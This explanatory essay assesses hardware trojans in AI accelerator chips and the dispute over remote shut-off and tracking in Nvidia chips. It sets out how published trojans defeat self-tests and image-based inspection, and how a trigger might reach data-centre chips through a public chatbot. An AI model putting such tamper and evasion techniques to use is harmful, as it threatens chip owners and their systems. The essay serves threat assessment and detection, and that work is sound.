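On an FPGA, an attacker may need only brief access to the finished device. *How to Attack the IoT with Hardware Trojans* (Paar, 2017) describes an experiment on 16 encryption designs that Paar's team found on the internet and had not studied beforehand. The team's software altered one small piece of the configuration file at a time, loaded the file and checked whether the output revealed the key. It succeeded with all 16 designs, in about two hours on average. None of the designs was a neural accelerator, but the experiment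 shows that an attacker doesn't always need the original design files or an understanding of the circuit.

AI chips are also traded outside their makers' control. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, US prosecutors have accused smuggling rings of trying to move more than $160 million worth of Nvidia processors to China. A smuggler could tamper with a circuit board or its software, but not with the silicon inside the chip.

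A foundry's management has the access to insert a trojan but is unlikely to do so unless a government forces it to cooperate. A foundry depends on its customers' trust, and a trojan in the masks would leave evidence in every chip made with them. If a customer found it, the foundry could lose most of its business. A single dishonest employee has less to lose but would find it harder to alter a layout without colleagues noticing.

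### Surviving the tests

The best evidence that a trojan can go undetected in testing comes from encryption hardware. In 2013, Becker, Paar and two colleagues published a trojan for a circuit that generates random encryption keys. The trojan changes only the doping of some transistors. The circuit normally holds 256 random bits, but the trojan fixes 224 of them at values the attacker has chosen. The keys still look random, but there are only $2^{32}$ (about 4 billion) possible keys instead of $2^{128}$, so an attacker can try them all within seconds.

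The circuit's self-test should have caught this. It feeds in a known input, reduces the 512-bit output to a 32-bit checksum and compares the checksum with a stored value. Paar explains that the team chose the fixed bits so that the wrong output had the right checksum. About one choice in 4 billion would work by chance, and a computer can try that many. A longer checksum would have made the search impractical.

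In 2021, Hoffmann and Paar published a design that also deceives someone who photographs the chip. It uses camouflaged gates, which have inputs that look connected but do nothing. An engineer who reconstructs the circuit from pictures sees ordinary encryption, but the real circuit hides the key in the random-looking starting value sent with each message. They had to camouflage only six signals, and the circuit hardly grew.

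Both trojans can be detected. In 2014, Sugawara and colleagues revealed doping changes with a scanning electron microscope. Paar himself suggests that anyone who suspects the camouflaged trojan collect starting values and look for repeats. If the trojan can produce only $2^{32}$ values for a given key, one will probably repeat within about 100,000 messages, whereas a clean circuit would practically never repeat one.

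These examples may also make neural hardware look more vulnerable than it is. Keys and starting values are supposed to be random, so a tester has no correct answer to compare them with. A neural accelerator, however, should always give the same scores for the same image, which makes wrong answers harder to hide. Comparing scores doesn't help against leaks, but defenders can also invent new tests after the chip is made, when the attacker can no longer improve the circuit.

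### Knowing the network

An attacker may be able to find out which network the victim uses. Smith and Ingram point out that companies often take trained models from public repositories, where the attacker can download and study the same file. Warnecke and colleagues' trojan is programmable, so an attacker can wait until the customer has chosen a network before programming it. Other payloads, such as copying whatever weights are in memory or stopping the chip, require little or no knowledge of the network.

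However, the weights on the chip may differ from those in the public file. As Smith and Ingram describe, developers often quantize or prune a model, or convert its file format, before installing it on a small device. A trojan that looks for exact weights or memory addresses could then fail to find them. Data-centre chips are even harder to target, because they may run many models in one day and their owners replace those models frequently.

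The need for this knowledge is therefore a serious obstacle to making a particular network misclassify a particular sign, but it hardly matters for sabotage.

### Reaching the trojan from outside

With Hoffmann and Paar's design, a leak can reach an attacker who never comes near the chip. The starting value is sent unencrypted with each encrypted message, so anyone who records the traffic can collect it. The Wi-Fi trojan of Barbaza and colleagues works similarly but requires a receiver nearby.

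Many accelerators also process input from strangers. An attacker could in principle send a trigger to a public chatbot without breaking into anything. They couldn't choose which of the data centre's chips received it, but this wouldn't matter if all of them contained the same trojan. The chatbot would then send its answer back to the attacker, as it does to any other user.

It is less clear that the trigger would arrive intact. The software converts the text into numbers, combines it with other users' requests and divides the work among many chips. An attacker would have to predict all this well enough to produce a rare pattern at one circuit. Using a counter as the trigger would avoid this problem, but the attacker would lose control over the timing. In an isolated system with no public input, delivering a trigger or collecting a leak might require an accomplice inside the building.

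### Easier attacks

The fifth condition is the hardest to meet, because software attacks are cheaper and have often worked. Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024 investigators found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. These models could run the attacker's code on the computer of anyone who loaded them. A year later, investigators were still finding models that exploited the same weakness.

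In late 2022, an attacker stole data from PyTorch users without needing a chip designer or access to a foundry. The attacker uploaded a malicious software package with the same name as a PyTorch component, and the installer used it instead of the genuine one. The package then collected user names, settings and private files and sent them out.

Someone with physical access may not need a trojan either. Smith and Ingram describe the Hermes attack, which recovers a complete neural network by reading the unencrypted data sent between a computer and its graphics chip.

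A trojan's one clear advantage over malicious software and models is that it stays in the chip through every reinstallation. It could also affect a military system that has no network connection and runs only software that its owner has checked. Most criminals almost always have an easier attack available, but a state that wants lasting access to a few well-protected targets may not.

### What has been found outside the laboratory

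Paar said in 2017, and again in 2022, that nobody had observed a true hardware trojan in the wild and that all examples came from academia. By his count, the annual number of publications mentioning hardware trojans or malicious hardware rose from 17 in 2007 to 1,140 in 2021.

The 2025 survey by Smith and Ingram describes real incidents involving models and software, but for trojans in AI chips it cites an academic review.

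How much this absence proves depends on how hard people have looked. If one chip design in 10,000 contained a trojan and laboratories had thoroughly examined 500 designs, they would have a 95% chance of finding nothing. The public record is therefore only weak evidence against a few careful trojans, though it is good evidence against widespread, clumsy ones. Companies and governments that find a trojan may also keep it secret, and a weakness that looks like an honest design mistake might never be counted as a trojan.

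One disputed case from the Cold War shows that governments can have both the motive and the opportunity to tamper with hardware. Paar describes strong indications that someone deliberately weakened the C-52, a cipher machine from the Swiss company Crypto AG, and mentions alleged cooperation between the company and intelligence services. If the allegation is correct, the company helped to undermine the security of its own product. The C-52 was not a computer chip, so the case is better evidence about the possible role of manufacturers than about hidden circuits.

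### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

The most prominent recent allegation about AI chips also concerns the maker. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export restrictions. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the US government allowed sales to resume, China's internet regulator summoned the company over "backdoor safety risks" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, Associated Press).

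The regulator cited unnamed American AI experts. According to Tang, these experts had revealed that Nvidia has mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. TRT World translated the claim to mean that the chips themselves have this technology. The difference matters because Nvidia could develop a shut-off function without putting it into the H20.

Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company also argued that such functions would help hackers.

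The allegation is possible but unproven. Neither side's published statement included technical evidence that an outsider could check. A regulator that had found a shut-off circuit could publish pictures of it or describe how to activate it, so that other laboratories could try to confirm the finding. Nvidia would have a much harder time proving that no such circuit exists. Both sides also had other interests at stake, since China wants to develop its own chips and Nvidia wants to sell there.

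Tracking is more plausible than remote shut-off. Bill Foster, a US congressman who designed chips as a physicist, told Reuters in 2025 that much of the technology for tracking was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. But that doesn't mean the chips are reporting their location to anyone.

### Proposals for tracking and licence checks

Nvidia has since introduced a location check openly. TRT World described an early version as optional software that customers install themselves. The chip exchanges messages with Nvidia's servers, and the delay gives an estimate of the distance. Signals in optical fibre travel at a speed $v$ of roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, so if a reply takes a time $t$, the chip's distance $d$ from the server is at most

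$$d = \frac{v\,t}{2}$$

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The chip must also prove its identity, or another computer near the server could answer for it.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. The version that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would give the government a year to require a mechanism that reliably verifies whether a chip has been illegally diverted. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), site inspections and sworn company statements would also qualify, so the mechanism need not be a circuit.

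The bill doesn't require a shut-off function. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by supporters at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes a clause under which the bill can't be read as requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Foster wants to go further with a separate bill, planned for 2027, that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before coming online, Infobae reports.

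Opponents question both the safety and the feasibility of such measures. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law compares them with the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s that gave the government a way to read users' messages. An AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in it in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used it. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Yet Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Foster, Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do the tracking. Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't comment on his account.

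On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. In early December, the Chip Security Act was still not law, but several members of Congress hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

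### How a built-in function differs from a trojan

A licence check has the same parts as a trojan. The missing licence is the trigger, and the payload stops the chip. A shut-off function from the maker would meet most of the five conditions. The maker controls the design and the tests, doesn't need to know the network, and could send the command through an ordinary software update or licence server. The main deterrent is the risk to the maker's business. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a loss of trust among overseas customers as Nvidia's central worry.

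Malice is a poor way to tell the two apart because people disagree about what counts as malicious. A US official might see a remote shut-off as law enforcement, while the chip's owner would see it as sabotage. Nvidia instead distinguishes optional software that the user controls from a permanent switch in the hardware. Its new rule for cloud companies weakens that distinction by requiring customers to run such software.

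Whether the owner knows about the function is a better test:

| Function | Does the owner know? | Can the owner refuse it? | Is it a hardware trojan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional location software | Yes | Yes | No |
| Location software required by the seller | Yes | Only by breaking the agreement | No |
| Announced licence check in the chip | Yes | No | No |
| Secret shut-off circuit | No | No | Yes |

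By this test, an announced licence check isn't a trojan, even if it can do as much damage as one. Its flaws could also help other attackers. For example, someone who stole the key that signs the licences might be able to disable chips all over the world. If an announced location check also secretly copied weights, the copying circuit would be a trojan.

To tell the difference without relying on the maker's word, an owner needs a complete specification of what the chip may send and receive and which commands it may execute. Without one, they can't recognise a function that doesn't belong. They or an independent laboratory also need the design files, to search for any path by which an outside signal could stop the chip. Images of several chips are needed to confirm that the silicon matches those files. Finally, the owner needs control over the firmware, the chip's built-in software, because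 the maker can update it after the sale and could add a shut-off function to a chip that had passed every inspection.

Few buyers will get all of this, but simpler tests can answer part of the question. An owner can disconnect a chip from the internet and keep using it. If it still works after a year, it probably doesn't need a licence that expires sooner. This test wouldn't reveal a circuit that waits for a command. Recording the network traffic would show whether the system contacts the maker, though encryption may hide what it sends. Blocking the traffic should stop most remote commands, but not a timer inside the chip or a trigger hidden in ordinary input.

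Nvidia lists independent validation among the things that make a product secure, but its blog post doesn't name any outside laboratory that has examined the H20 for a shut-off function. A published examination would be much stronger evidence than a denial, although it would cover only the chips and firmware version tested.
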